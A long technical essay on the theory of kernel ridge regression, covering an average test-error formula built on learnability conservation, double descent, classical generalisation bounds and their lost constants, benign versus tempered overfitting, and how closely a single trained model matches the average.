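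The law implies that a kernel that learns some functions from few examples must be worse at others. One example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of d bits contains an odd number of ones. For odd d, the bits have 2^(d−1) odd-sized subsets, each with its own parity function. For any rotation-invariant kernel, which includes the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network, the parity of the whole string has the lowest learnability of these functions. Its learnability is therefore at most n/2^(d−1), and its test error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². With 21 bits, a test error of 0.25 requires at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings.

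Each new example adds one unit to the supply, which the modes share in proportion to Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), so modes with Lᵢ near 1/2 gain the most. A positive ridge uses up part of the supply, equal to the term δ/κ in the equation for κ.

The formula also shows that training on a few examples can give a higher test error than training on none. At very small n, the test error on a target that consists of mode i rises with n if λᵢ is below Σλⱼ²/(2(Σλⱼ + δ)). If the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with zero ridge, this threshold is 0.33, so the error rises at first for every mode except the strongest. It rises because the regression fits part of the labels with stronger modes that the target does not contain.

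Simon and colleagues note that the same equations describe a gas of particles that cannot share an energy level. The n examples correspond to the particles, the eigenmodes to the levels, and learnability to the probability that a level is occupied. The analogy gives an explicit approximation for κ at zero ridge: the sum of the products of all possible choices of n different eigenvalues, divided by the same sum for choices of n − 1. For the 200 equal modes and 100 examples, this gives 1.01λ instead of λ.

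### Double descent

With more data, the error in the 200-mode example first falls, then rises without limit as n approaches 200, and then falls again. The table also gives the formula's result for a ridge of 0.1, with each eigenvalue set to 1/200.

| n | Learnability, zero ridge | E₀, zero ridge | Test error by the formula, zero ridge | Exact average for Gaussian features, zero ridge | Test error by the formula, ridge 0.1 |
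|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 137 | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 180 | 0.90 | 10 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.42 |
| 198 | 0.99 | 100 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 0.37 |
| 202 | 1 | 101 | 10.1 | 20.1 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Below 200 examples, the learnability is n/200 and the test error is (1 − n/200) + σ²/(1 − n/200). As n increases, the first term, from the signal not yet learned, shrinks steadily, but the second term, from the noise, grows. At 180 examples the model is no better than one that always predicts zero. Above 200 examples there are more examples than modes, so all the modes are fully learned and the test error is σ²n/(n − 200). The test error therefore peaks at 200 examples, and would not do so without noise.

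The peak occurs where the model has just enough freedom to fit the labels. With 199 examples and 200 weights, a perfect fit exists, but there is little choice among perfect fits, and matching the noise may require enormous weights. A perfect fit with small weights is available when there are many more weights than examples, while with many more examples than weights no perfect fit exists and the noise averages out. E₀ becomes infinite when the whole supply of learnability goes to the first n modes. Simon and colleagues describe this as overconfidence that the true function lies in those modes, and find that spreading the supply more widely makes the fit less sensitive to noise.

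A ridge removes the peak, but too large a ridge slows learning. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) solves the equal-mode case for any ridge. If the eigenvalues add up to 1 and the signal power is 1, the best ridge equals the noise variance at every sample size. With 200 examples, a ridge of 0.1 reduces the total learnability from 200 to 146, which lowers E₀ to 2.1 and gives a test error of 0.37.

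The term "double descent" is better known from experiments that enlarge the model while keeping the data fixed. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) study this version for linear regression in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. With 100 examples, a signal power of 1 spread evenly over the features and a noise variance of 0.1, the error is 0.20 for 50 features and infinite at 100. It then falls to 0.63 at 146 features and climbs slowly towards 1.1. Small models are best in this set-up, which is not what people observe in neural networks. If the features are instead noisy measurements of a few hidden variables on which the labels depend, each additional feature gives more information about those variables. For natural settings, the error past the peak then falls steadily and is lowest for infinitely many features.

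Large groups of equal modes arise naturally when a rotation-invariant kernel is applied to inputs spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the linear functions form a group of 100 modes and the quadratic functions a group of about 5,000. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, show that regression learns these groups in stages, the linear functions with around 100 examples and the quadratic ones with thousands. Canatar and colleagues find that each stage follows the equal-mode formula, with the signal in all later groups acting as extra noise and their eigenvalues acting as an extra ridge. A learning curve can therefore have several peaks, one per stage. The peaks are small or absent when the eigenvalues fall slowly, because the later groups then provide a large ridge.

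### The least-squares figures

Ordinary least squares with d = 100 independent features is the equal-mode case with more examples than modes. All learnabilities are 1, so with noise variance 1 the formula reduces to n/(n − d).

| n | Formula | Exact average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 110 | 11.0 | 12.1 |

The formula gives an excess error of d/(n − d), while the exact value is d/(n − d − 1). The difference matters only when n is close to d. Hastie and colleagues state the same expression as the limit for large n and d. Their result holds under mild conditions for any linear transformation of independent features, including non-Gaussian ones.

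In this theory, the average training error is (δ/(nκ))² times the average test error. As the ridge shrinks to zero in the least-squares case, δ/κ approaches n − d, so the training error becomes (1 − d/n)² × n/(n − d) = 1 − d/n, which is the known value. The ratio does not involve the true function, so one can estimate the test error from the training data without knowing the λᵢ or vᵢ.

### The derivation and its one large assumption

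Earlier derivations relied on the replica method or random matrix theory. Simon and colleagues replace most of that mathematics with the conservation law.

1. Write the true function and the fit as combinations of eigenmodes, so that v̂ = Tv. The matrix T depends on the values of the eigenmodes at the training inputs. This step is exact.
2. Treat the ridge as a tiny equal addition to every eigenvalue, and the noise as signal in an extra mode with eigenvalue zero. Both can then wait until the end. This is accurate when there are far more modes than examples and the next step holds.
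3. Replace the values of the eigenmodes at the training inputs with independent Gaussian numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. This is the Gaussian universality assumption.
4. Reverse the sign of all the Gaussian numbers of one mode. Their distribution stays the same, so the entries of T off the diagonal must average to zero. This is exact, given step 3.
5. Separate mode i from the others. Exact algebra turns its diagonal entry in T into λᵢ/(λᵢ + κᵢ), where κᵢ depends on the training inputs and the other eigenvalues but not on λᵢ.
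6. Replace every κᵢ with a single number κ. The argument is that, for large n, κᵢ hardly varies between training sets, and that adding or removing one mode among very many hardly changes it. Simon and colleagues give reasons for this but no proof.
7. Use the conservation law. The average diagonal entries must add up to n, which fixes κ. This is exact.
8. Differentiate the average of T with respect to the eigenvalues. This gives the variances of its entries, and hence E₀ and the test error, without any new approximation.

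Step 3 is the strong assumption. Eigenmodes are uncorrelated by definition, but they are not independent. On a circle, for example, the modes are sines and cosines of the angle θ, and cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so the value of cos θ determines the value of cos 2θ. The assumption often works because many properties of large random matrices depend only on the means and covariances of their entries, much as a sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term.

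The formula is inaccurate on the circle. Let the eigenvalue of frequency k be proportional to 1/k², with a very large eigenvalue for the constant function and zero ridge. The penalty is then proportional to the average squared slope, so the fit joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. The formula gives frequency k a learnability of n²/(n² + π²k²), and E₀ is 2 for any large n. The error of straight-line interpolation can also be averaged exactly. At a random position between two noisy labels, the prediction picks up two thirds of the noise variance on average. Adding the test label's own noise gives a true factor of 5/3 for pure noise. With 100 examples and a target of frequency 10, the formula gives an error of 0.016 from missed signal, while the true value is 0.085. The formula underestimates this error because it does not account for the occasional wide gaps between training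 points. If the noise variance is 0.1, the two mistakes partly cancel, and the formula gives a total error of 0.22, while the true total is 0.25.

A formula that depends only on the eigenvalues cannot fix this, because it would give the same answer for independent Gaussian features with the same eigenvalues, whose noise factor would be close to 2. In *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, Sollich and Halees (2002) used an exactly solvable example to show that both approximations and bounds have such limits in principle. They also found that their approximations were usually much closer to the true learning curve than existing bounds.

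### Several routes to the same equations

Sollich (2001), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, was the first to derive the formula. Gaussian process regression starts from assumptions about how smooth the true function is and how noisy the labels are. Its average prediction matches that of kernel ridge regression, with the assumed noise variance as the ridge. Earlier theory covered the case where these assumptions are correct. Sollich allowed the "student" to assume a different smoothness and noise level from those of the "teacher" that generated the data. He calculated how one more example changes the fit, which involves the average of a fraction. He approximated this average by averaging the numerator and denominator separately, then treated the number of examples n as continuous to get a differential equation he could solve. A replica calculation showed that the result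 becomes exact as the number of input dimensions grows. He found that when a student assumes too little noise, its test error can have any number of peaks as n grows, and his simulations with ten-bit inputs showed up to three.

Nearly two decades later, the link between wide neural networks and kernels revived interest in the problem. Bordelon and colleagues adapted Sollich's method to calculate the error in each eigenmode, and they got the same results with the replica method. Canatar and colleagues extended the replica calculation to noisy labels and to functions that the kernel cannot fully represent. The part of the function that the kernel cannot represent acts as noise.

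These replica calculations make the Gaussian assumption at a different step, which the supplement to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) shows in detail. The error of a candidate function at a random input is a sum of many uncorrelated contributions, one per mode, plus noise, and the calculation treats this sum as Gaussian. The supplement also shows that when test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, the equation for κ stays the same, but the error depends on how the eigenmodes overlap under the test distribution. Modes that were uncorrelated in training can then contribute jointly.

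Jacot and colleagues state the Gaussian assumption explicitly and use random matrix theory to bound the remaining approximation errors. Their bounds become infinite as the ridge goes to zero, the case that corresponds to fully trained wide networks. They argue that such a formula is useful because bounds on the error of kernel regression mostly concern its rate and contain constant factors that are hard to control in practice, so they help little in choosing a kernel for a data set of a given size.

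Statisticians including Hastie and colleagues proved equivalent equations for linear regression by assuming from the start that the features are linear combinations of independent random numbers. Simon and colleagues observe that kernel and linear-regression researchers had been working on virtually the same problem, largely unaware of each other. Simon and colleagues add the conservation law and a simpler form of the equations.

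### Other learning rules

Few learning rules have a solution like this, which gives the average test error for almost any data from the eigenvalues, the target coefficients and n. Linear and kernel regression do, as does random-feature regression, which trains only the last layer of a network and leaves the other weights random. Loureiro and colleagues extended the theory in 2021 from squared error to other convex losses.

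The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training input, has a partial solution. For n random points on a circle, the average test error is

Σ 2π²k²/(π²k² + n²)·v_k² + 2σ²,

where the sum runs over all frequencies k. The distance to the nearest training point is random with a known distribution, and averaging over it gives each term. On the surface of a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined, the factor for each frequency is 2 − 2e^(−πk²/n) instead, where k² is the sum of the squared frequencies in the two directions.

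With the nearest-neighbour rule, as in kernel regression, each frequency contributes separately, and low frequencies need fewer examples. The rule's learnabilities on the circle are n²/(n² + π²k²), the same as the kernel formula gives for straight-line interpolation, and they add up to n, so the conservation law holds here too. But the errors differ. With 100 examples, a target of frequency 10 and a noise variance of 0.1, the nearest-neighbour error is 0.38, compared with 0.25 for straight lines. Copying a single label adds the full noise variance however much data there is, and it also follows a smooth curve less closely than straight lines do.

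Extending the nearest-neighbour solution to arbitrary data is difficult because nobody knows which functions should replace the eigenmodes. On a circle or a torus, symmetry singles out sines and cosines. In kernel regression, the kernel and the input distribution define the eigenmodes even without symmetry, but the nearest-neighbour rule has no kernel. Kernel smoothing, which predicts a weighted average of nearby labels, looks like a good candidate for a similar solution because its predictions also depend linearly on the training labels. Decision trees lack this property because the labels determine where the tree splits the data.

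## Where a bound loses the constant factor, and whether it must

Kernel regression has both an accurate formula for the average test error and classical bounds on it, so one can find out exactly where a bound becomes loose. Simon, in *Backsolving classical generalization bounds from the modern kernel regression eigenframework*, starts from the formula and weakens it, one inequality at a time, until it becomes a bound of the classical kind. For noise-free labels and the best choice of ridge, he obtains

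average test error ≤ (4/n) × max K(x, x) × Σvᵢ²/λᵢ.

The sum is the squared *kernel norm* of the true function, the same quantity that ridge regression penalises in the fitted function. It stays the same when the input distribution changes, although every coefficient vᵢ and eigenvalue λᵢ may change. The bound therefore holds for any input distribution and needs only two numbers, whereas the formula needs the whole spectrum for one distribution.

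The derivation has four steps.

1. Choose the ridge so that the learnabilities add up to n/2. The best ridge can only give a lower error.
2. Replace E₀ = n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) with n/(n − ΣLᵢ), which is 2. This is valid because Lᵢ² is never larger than Lᵢ.
3. Replace Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² with κ times the squared kernel norm, which is always at least as large.
4. Replace κ with its upper limit, 2 × max K(x, x)/n. This limit follows from step 1, because each Lᵢ is at most λᵢ/κ and the eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x).

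Suppose the kernel has 200 equal modes with eigenvalue 1/200, the signal power is 1, and there are 100 noiseless examples. One such case is linear regression on points spread evenly over the unit sphere in 200 dimensions, where K(x, x) = 1 for every input. The squared kernel norm is 200, so the bound is 8.

| Step | Value | Factor lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact error at the best ridge, which is zero | 0.50 | – |
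| Ridge of 0.75, so that the learnabilities add up to 50 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| E₀ replaced with 2 | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| Sum over modes replaced with κ × squared norm | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| κ replaced with its upper limit | 8.00 | 1.33 |

The bound is 16 times the true error and eight times the error of always predicting zero. It equals 800/n, so it falls to 1 only at 800 examples, although 200 are enough to learn the function exactly. No sample size gives a factor below 16 for this kernel.

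Most of the loss occurs in step 3, which multiplies the contribution of each mode by (λᵢ + κ)²/(λᵢκ). This factor is 4 when λᵢ = κ and larger otherwise, so the inequality still holds if we divide the replacement by 4. The constant in the final bound then falls from 4 to 1, and the bound in the example falls from 8 to 2.

The true error in the example is 0.5, so any valid bound of this form needs a constant of at least 1/4. A bound with that constant would be exact at 100 examples, but at 200 it would be 0.25 when the true error is zero. No better proof can remove this gap, because it comes from summarising the spectrum and the target in a single number.

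### Decisions that need the constant

Simon's bound is useful because it implies that kernel regression can learn any function with a finite kernel norm, with an error that falls at least as fast as 1/n. But it is a poor guide to choosing the ridge. Whatever the noise, the constant in the four-step derivation is smallest when the ridge makes the learnabilities add up to n/2. With a noise variance of 0.1 in the 200-mode example, this rule again gives a ridge of 0.75 and an average error of 0.76. The best ridge, 0.1, gives an error of 0.67, and no ridge gives 0.70. In practice, people usually avoid the problem by trying several ridges on held-out data.

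Comparing two models at a given sample size also requires the constant factor. Suppose kernel A has 200 equal modes that contain all of a noise-free target, while kernel B has 50 equal modes that contain 90% of its power. For B, the missing 10% acts as noise. Without a ridge, the average error is 1 − n/200 for A and, above 50 examples, 0.1n/(n − 50) for B. At 100 examples, the error is 0.50 for A and 0.20 for B. B has the lower error from 59 to 171 examples, and A from 172 onwards. A comparison of rates would always favour A, because its error goes to zero and B's never falls below 0.1. The kernel-norm bound is infinite for B, since B cannot represent the target.

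Cabannes and Vigogna (2023), in *How many samples are needed to leverage smoothness?*, show that rates can be misleading when there are many input variables. In classical theory, if the target has s derivatives and d input variables, the excess error after n examples can fall like n^(−2s/(2s+d)), which is fast when the target is smooth enough. But the constant factor grows rapidly with d. A polynomial of degree four in 100 variables has about 4.6 million coefficients. Cabannes and Vigogna prove that for any learning method, some polynomial of that degree leaves an average excess error of at least 4.6 million/n times the noise variance. Even though this bound falls as 1/n, the error with a million examples can still be 4.6 times the noise variance.

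They call the period before the asymptotic rate sets in a *transitory regime* and argue that much of applied machine learning may take place there. In one of their illustrations, the relative difference between the true error and the asymptotic expression can be up to 100/n, where n is the number of examples. At 10,000 examples the difference is at most 1%, but at ten examples the error can be 11 times the asymptotic value.

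### Can more data hurt?

The error can rise with the sample size n even when its upper bound falls. If a proof places the error between c/n and 16c/n, the error could still increase by a factor of nearly sixteen as the sample grows. Such a rise occurs in double descent, as the error approaches its peak. To rule out a rise, a proof has to determine the error almost exactly.

*On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) gives proofs of this kind. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Earlier researchers had constructed simple cases in which it gets worse on average with more data because the assumed family of distributions does not contain the true distribution. They asked whether this could also happen when the family does contain it, which was an open question even for estimating the variance of a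 single Gaussian variable with a known mean. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, found the proofs, while Sellke and Yin posed follow-up questions and checked the results.

In the one-variable case, they measure the error by the KL divergence from the true distribution to the fitted one. Its average over samples is

½ × (ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2) + n/(n − 2) − 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The average is infinite for one or two examples, 0.82 for three, 0.36 for four and 0.07 for ten. Every additional example reduces it, and by less than the example before. Similar results hold for Gaussian vectors, and these cover linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise if the loss is the logarithmic one.

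This is compatible with double descent. For a Gaussian vector of dimension d, the average is infinite until n exceeds d + 1, so the falling curve starts to the right of the peak. The error rises towards the peak when there are fewer examples than weights. The theorems do not cover that case, because many perfect fits exist and so the maximum likelihood estimate is not unique.

### The price of fitting noise

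Whether a model can safely fit noisy labels perfectly also depends on a constant factor. In *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, Zhou, Simon and colleagues (2023) define the *cost of overfitting* as the test error with zero ridge divided by the test error with the best ridge. Using the average-error formula, they show that this ratio is at most E₀, the overfitting factor at zero ridge, for any target function.

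The formula multiplies an overfitting factor, which is at least 1, by the sum of the missed signal and the noise. Reducing the ridge reduces the missed signal, so this sum is smallest at zero ridge, and the error at any ridge is at least that smallest sum. The zero-ridge error is E₀ times the same sum, so it is at most E₀ times the error at any other ridge. No smaller factor works in general, because the ratio of the zero-ridge error to the best-ridge error equals E₀ when the labels are pure noise. In the 200-mode example with 100 examples, E₀ is 2, so fitting the labels perfectly can at most double the error compared with the best ridge. With a noise variance of 0.1, it raises the error by 4%.

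*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their test error as n goes to infinity with noisy labels. Overfitting is *benign* if the error approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest possible value, *tempered* if it approaches a finite value above σ², and *catastrophic* if it goes to infinity. In classification, overfitting is catastrophic if the method ends up no better than random guessing.

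In kernel regression without a ridge, the eigenvalues determine which regime applies. The learnabilities Lᵢ add up to n, so E₀ equals n/ΣLᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), where the sum measures how many modes are only partly learned. If λᵢ = i^(−α), the sum is about n/α and E₀ approaches α. If λᵢ = e^(−i), learnability drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a few modes, so the sum is about 1 for any n and E₀ is about n.

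Zhou and Simon's paper also gives a general test, in which the limit of k/rₖ determines the regime for any fixed spectrum with infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues. Here rₖ is the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the largest of those eigenvalues, and is a rough count of the modes in the tail.

| Eigenvalues | Limit of k/rₖ | Test error as n grows, zero ridge | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
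| 1/(i ln² i) | 0 | σ² | Benign |
| i^(−α), with α > 1 | α − 1 | ασ² | Tempered |
| e^(−i) | Infinite | Infinite | Catastrophic |

A bound that guarantees an error "of order σ²" holds for both the benign and the tempered spectrum, because their errors differ only by a constant factor. With any fixed positive ridge, all three cases, including the catastrophic one, become benign.

The *Laplace kernel*, which decays exponentially with the distance between two inputs, has eigenvalues proportional to i^(−(d+1)/d) for inputs on a d-dimensional surface. Its error therefore approaches (1 + 1/d)σ², which is 2σ² in one dimension and 1.1σ² in ten. The eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks decay at the same rate on a sphere, so overfitting is tempered for them too. The *Gaussian kernel*, which decays exponentially with the square of the distance, has eigenvalues that decay like e^(−i^(2/d)),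 and its overfitting is catastrophic. Mallinar and colleagues confirmed these results by fitting pure noise on a sphere. They know of no standard kernel that overfits benignly in a fixed dimension.

Labels such as "tempered" and "catastrophic" describe the limit of infinite samples, so they lose constants as well. For eigenvalues of exactly e^(−i^(2/d)) with d = 10, the formula gives an E₀ of about 1.5 at 10,000 examples and 3.3 at a million. At 10,000 examples, this "catastrophic" spectrum therefore has a lower E₀ than the "tempered" Laplace kernel in one dimension, where E₀ is 2. Consistent with this, experiments by Mallinar and colleagues found that in higher dimensions the error of the Gaussian kernel started to grow only at larger sample sizes.

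They also trained neural networks on images with some labels flipped. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, networks trained until they fitted every label had a test error that levelled off above zero as n grew, at a level that rose with the proportion of flipped labels. On pictures of the digits 0 and 1, networks stopped early in training came close to zero error despite the flipped labels. Deep networks that fit their training data perfectly therefore look tempered in these experiments, although kernel theory does not formally cover them.

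### Bounds that settle the conditions

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, had already found when overfitting is benign, with upper and lower bounds that hold at any sample size. They study the shortest weight vector that fits all the training labels. Let k* be the first k for which rₖ is at least b times n, where b is a constant. Let R be the square of the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. Like rₖ, R is an effective number of modes. Up to constants, the noise adds

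σ² × (k*/n + n/R)

to the test error. Regression fits the k* strong modes as ordinary least squares would, which gives k*/n. The rest of the noise spreads over R weak modes, where it has little effect on predictions if R is much larger than n. Overfitting is benign if k*/n and n/R both go to zero, provided that the sum of the eigenvalues, relative to the largest, is also small compared with n. The matching lower bound shows that no analysis can do without the conditions on k*/n and n/R.

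The theorem does not determine the size of the error, because it multiplies the upper bound by a constant c and divides the lower bound by c. The proof shows that a suitable c exists but does not compute it. Suppose there are ten modes with eigenvalue 1, 10,000 modes with eigenvalue 1/10,000, and 1,000 examples. Then k* is 10 for any b up to 10, R is 10,000, and the expression is 0.11σ². If c were 10, the theorem would allow an average effect as small as 0.011σ² and, with 95% confidence, an effect as large as 3.3σ². Overfitting could therefore barely raise the error or more than quadruple it. The average-error formula gives 0.12σ².

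Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, prove similar pairs of bounds for ridge regression, again matching up to a constant. The cost-of-overfitting paper improves on this by giving a bound on E₀ with no unknown constants. The bound is (1 − k/n)⁻² × (1 − n/R)⁻¹ for any k below n, where R is computed from the modes after the k-th and must exceed n. With k = 10 in the example, the bound is 1.134 and the exact value is 1.121. For 1,000 examples spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, it limits the cost of overfitting to 1.54 for any kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs, if the linear modes are the strong ones. But Zhou and colleagues derive these results from an average-error formula that nobody has proved for general kernels, so the results are not guarantees in the sense of Bartlett and colleagues.

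### Uniform convergence with a constant of one

To prove that overfitting is benign, a bound must approach σ². A bound of 2σ² has the right rate but would also hold if overfitting doubled the error. For years this seemed to rule out uniform convergence, because its bounds had enormous constants. One general bound from 2010 for weight vectors of limited length has a hidden factor of 200,000 ln³ n, which is about 66 million at 1,000 examples.

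Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, reduced the leading constant to 1 for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample works because a two-sided bound must also cover rules that do badly on the training sample. Koehler and colleagues avoid the problem by covering only weight vectors that fit the sample perfectly and have length at most B. Let T be the sum of the eigenvalues, leaving out a few of the largest where this helps. With high probability, every such weight vector satisfies

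test error ≤ (1 + γ) × B²T/n,

where γ is a correction that shrinks as the problem grows. They then show that the shortest perfect fit has a length of at most about W + σ√(n/T), where W is the length of the true weight vector. Substituting this for B gives

test error ≤ about (σ + W√(T/n))².

Fitting the noise requires weights whose squared length grows in proportion to n, but the bound divides by n, so this growth cancels. When W²T/n is small, the bound's limit is σ². A leading constant of 2 instead of 1 would make it 2σ².

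Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extend the result to models that do not fit the training data perfectly. Up to small corrections, their bound is

√(test error) ≤ √(training error) + complexity term.

Ordinary least squares shows how sharp this is. Let e be the excess error and ρ = d/n the number of features per example. The average training error is σ²(1 − ρ), and the complexity term for an unrestricted weight vector is √(eρ). Squaring both sides gives

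σ² + e ≤ (σ√(1 − ρ) + √(eρ))²,

which rearranges to

(√(e(1 − ρ)) − σ√ρ)² ≤ 0.

The square cannot be negative, so it must be zero, which gives e = σ²ρ/(1 − ρ) = σ²d/(n − d). The average-error formula gives the same value, so an inequality that holds for all weight vectors at once has reproduced the typical error, including its constant.

Both proofs use Gordon's comparison theorem for Gaussian variables. The hard part of uniform convergence is finding the largest value, over all weights, of a random expression that contains the whole n × d input matrix. Gordon's theorem replaces that matrix with two random vectors, one with n entries and one with d. The largest value of the simpler expression bounds that of the original and can be calculated almost exactly.

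The constant of 1 applies in the limit, and the proven corrections are large at ordinary sample sizes. Koehler and colleagues' theorem applies only when the correction γ is at most 1, and γ contains a constant that the proof puts at up to 66. With ten strong modes and a failure probability of 25%, meeting this condition takes more than 80,000 examples. In the *Optimistic Rates* theorem, the corresponding correction can still be 33% at 10,000 examples. These proofs show that uniform convergence can give the right constant in the limit, but they do not give tight bounds for a data set of 1,000 examples.

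### What the sharp proofs assume

Koehler and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs and labels that are a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The derivation of the average-error formula also treats the features as Gaussian, though it allows any target function. So a worst-case analysis over weights arrives at the same constant as the average-case analysis when the two make nearly the same assumptions about the data. Koehler and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for much wider classes of data but do not prove it. They also consider it a challenge to extend the result to deep networks.

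In *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2023) object that these assumptions fail for the kernels people use. Bartlett and colleagues, for example, require independent features whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a Gaussian variable. For a Gaussian kernel with a single Gaussian input, the third and higher moments of the eigenmodes grow without limit as the mode index increases, so extreme values are far from rare. Barzilai and Shamir prove upper bounds under much milder conditions, which cover common kernels, any ridge and any sample size, but these bounds again contain unspecified constants. In a fixed input dimension, they show that fitting noise is "nearly tempered", meaning that its effect cannot grow quickly with n, but they do not obtain a value such as ασ².

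The average-error formula has the same weakness. In the example on the circle, where the features are not Gaussian, it underestimates the error from missed signal by a factor of five. So whether an analysis gets the constant right depends more on the strength of its assumptions than on whether it treats the average or the worst case.

Strong assumptions matter less when examples greatly outnumber modes. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Test Error of Finite-Rank Kernel Ridge Regression*, by Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues, studies kernels with a finite number of modes M, as when retraining only the last layer of a network. It assumes that extreme values of each eigenmode are rare, which is true of any bounded eigenmode, but the modes need not be independent. Its upper and lower bounds meet as the number of examples n grows. Noise with variance σ² adds σ²M/n to the error, with a relative uncertainty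 of about √(ln n/n) plus smaller terms. For 100 modes and 10,000 examples, that is 0.01σ² to within about 3%, and the exact value for Gaussian features is 0.0101σ². The paper also removes a factor of 4 from an earlier bound on the error caused by the ridge. The method requires n to be larger than M, so it does not apply to models that can fit noisy labels perfectly because they have more modes than examples.

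A formula can also have the opposite defect and lose the rate. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, point out that an approximation with a small absolute error may not show how fast a shrinking error falls. A formula accurate to within 0.01 is useful for an error of 0.5 but cannot distinguish 0.001 from 0.0001. Lu and colleagues study inputs on a sphere whose dimension grows with the sample, and prove upper and lower bounds of the same order, with unknown constants, for every strength of the ridge down to zero. These bounds determine when removing a ridge that achieves the best possible rate preserves that rate, and when weakening it increases the error by a power of the dimension.

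Even with the same assumptions and the same constant, the two kinds of result cover different models. The average-error formula applies to the exact ridge solution and requires the coefficients of the true function. Koehler and colleagues' bound applies to every sufficiently short perfect fit, and one can calculate its main term from the length of the trained weights and the variance of the inputs. If training stops at a perfect fit 10% longer than the shortest one, the bound's limit in the benign case rises from σ² to about 1.21σ², whichever perfect fit of that length it is.

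## When one trained model matches the average

The formula for kernel regression averages the test error over all the training sets that a source of data could produce, but in practice a model is trained on only one. The average predicts the result of a single run if the test error concentrates, meaning that nearly every training set gives about the same test error. The trained models may still differ greatly unless the learned function also concentrates, which is a stronger condition.

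The kernel with equal eigenmodes is a useful example of the difference because it has an exact solution when the features are Gaussian. Suppose the ridge is zero, the target has signal power 1 and no noise, and there are half as many examples as modes. The regression then recovers only the part of the target that lies in a random subspace with one dimension per example.

| Modes | Examples | Average test error | Range of the middle 95% of runs | Average squared difference between two models trained on separate samples |
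|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.025–0.975 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.21–0.79 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.50 |

With 1,000 examples, almost every run has a test error close to 0.50, so the average predicts the error of a single run well. But two models trained on separate samples are as far from each other as each is from the target, and increasing the problem size does not bring them closer.

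The overfitting factor E₀ gives the size of this disagreement. Simon and colleagues split the average test error E into two parts. The first, E/E₀, is the error of the average model, obtained by training on many separate samples and averaging the predictions. The rest, a share (E₀ − 1)/E₀ of E, is the average squared distance between a single model and the average model. In the table E₀ is 2, so half of the test error comes from differences between models, and averaging many of them would reduce the error from 0.50 to 0.25.

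When E₀ is close to 1, the trained models make nearly the same predictions. For ordinary least squares with 100 features, 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, E₀ and the test error are both 1.01, and the average squared difference between two trained models is only 0.02. But models can make similar predictions without being accurate. With 200 equal modes of eigenvalue 1/200 and 100 examples, a ridge of 8.55 lowers E₀ to 1.005. The models are then similar because they all predict values close to zero, and the test error is 0.91.

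### Many small contributions

The test error is a sum of contributions from many eigenmodes, and a sum of many small independent terms varies little relative to its mean. For example, the average of D squared standard Gaussian numbers has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/D), which is 14% for 100 terms and 1.4% for 10,000. The variation is small only if no single term dominates. If one term carries half the total weight, the standard deviation stays above 70% of the mean however many other terms there are.

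In kernel regression, the random choice of training inputs affects the matrix T, which turns the target coefficients into the learned ones. On average, T is diagonal, with the learnabilities Lᵢ as entries. In a particular run, it also has small random entries off the diagonal, which make the learned coefficient of mode i depend on the target's coefficient for mode j. Simon and colleagues derive a standard deviation of Lᵢ(1 − Lⱼ)/√(n − ΣL²) for these entries, where ΣL² is the sum of the squared learnabilities.

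Suppose there are 200 equal modes and 100 training examples, and the whole target is mode 1. The model learns a coefficient of about 0.50 for mode 1, give or take 0.05, which leaves an error of 0.25. The other 199 coefficients should be zero, but each is typically off by 0.035, and their squares add up to another 0.25. A different training set changes all 199 of them and so gives a different function, but the sum of their squares hardly changes, so the test error stays near 0.50.

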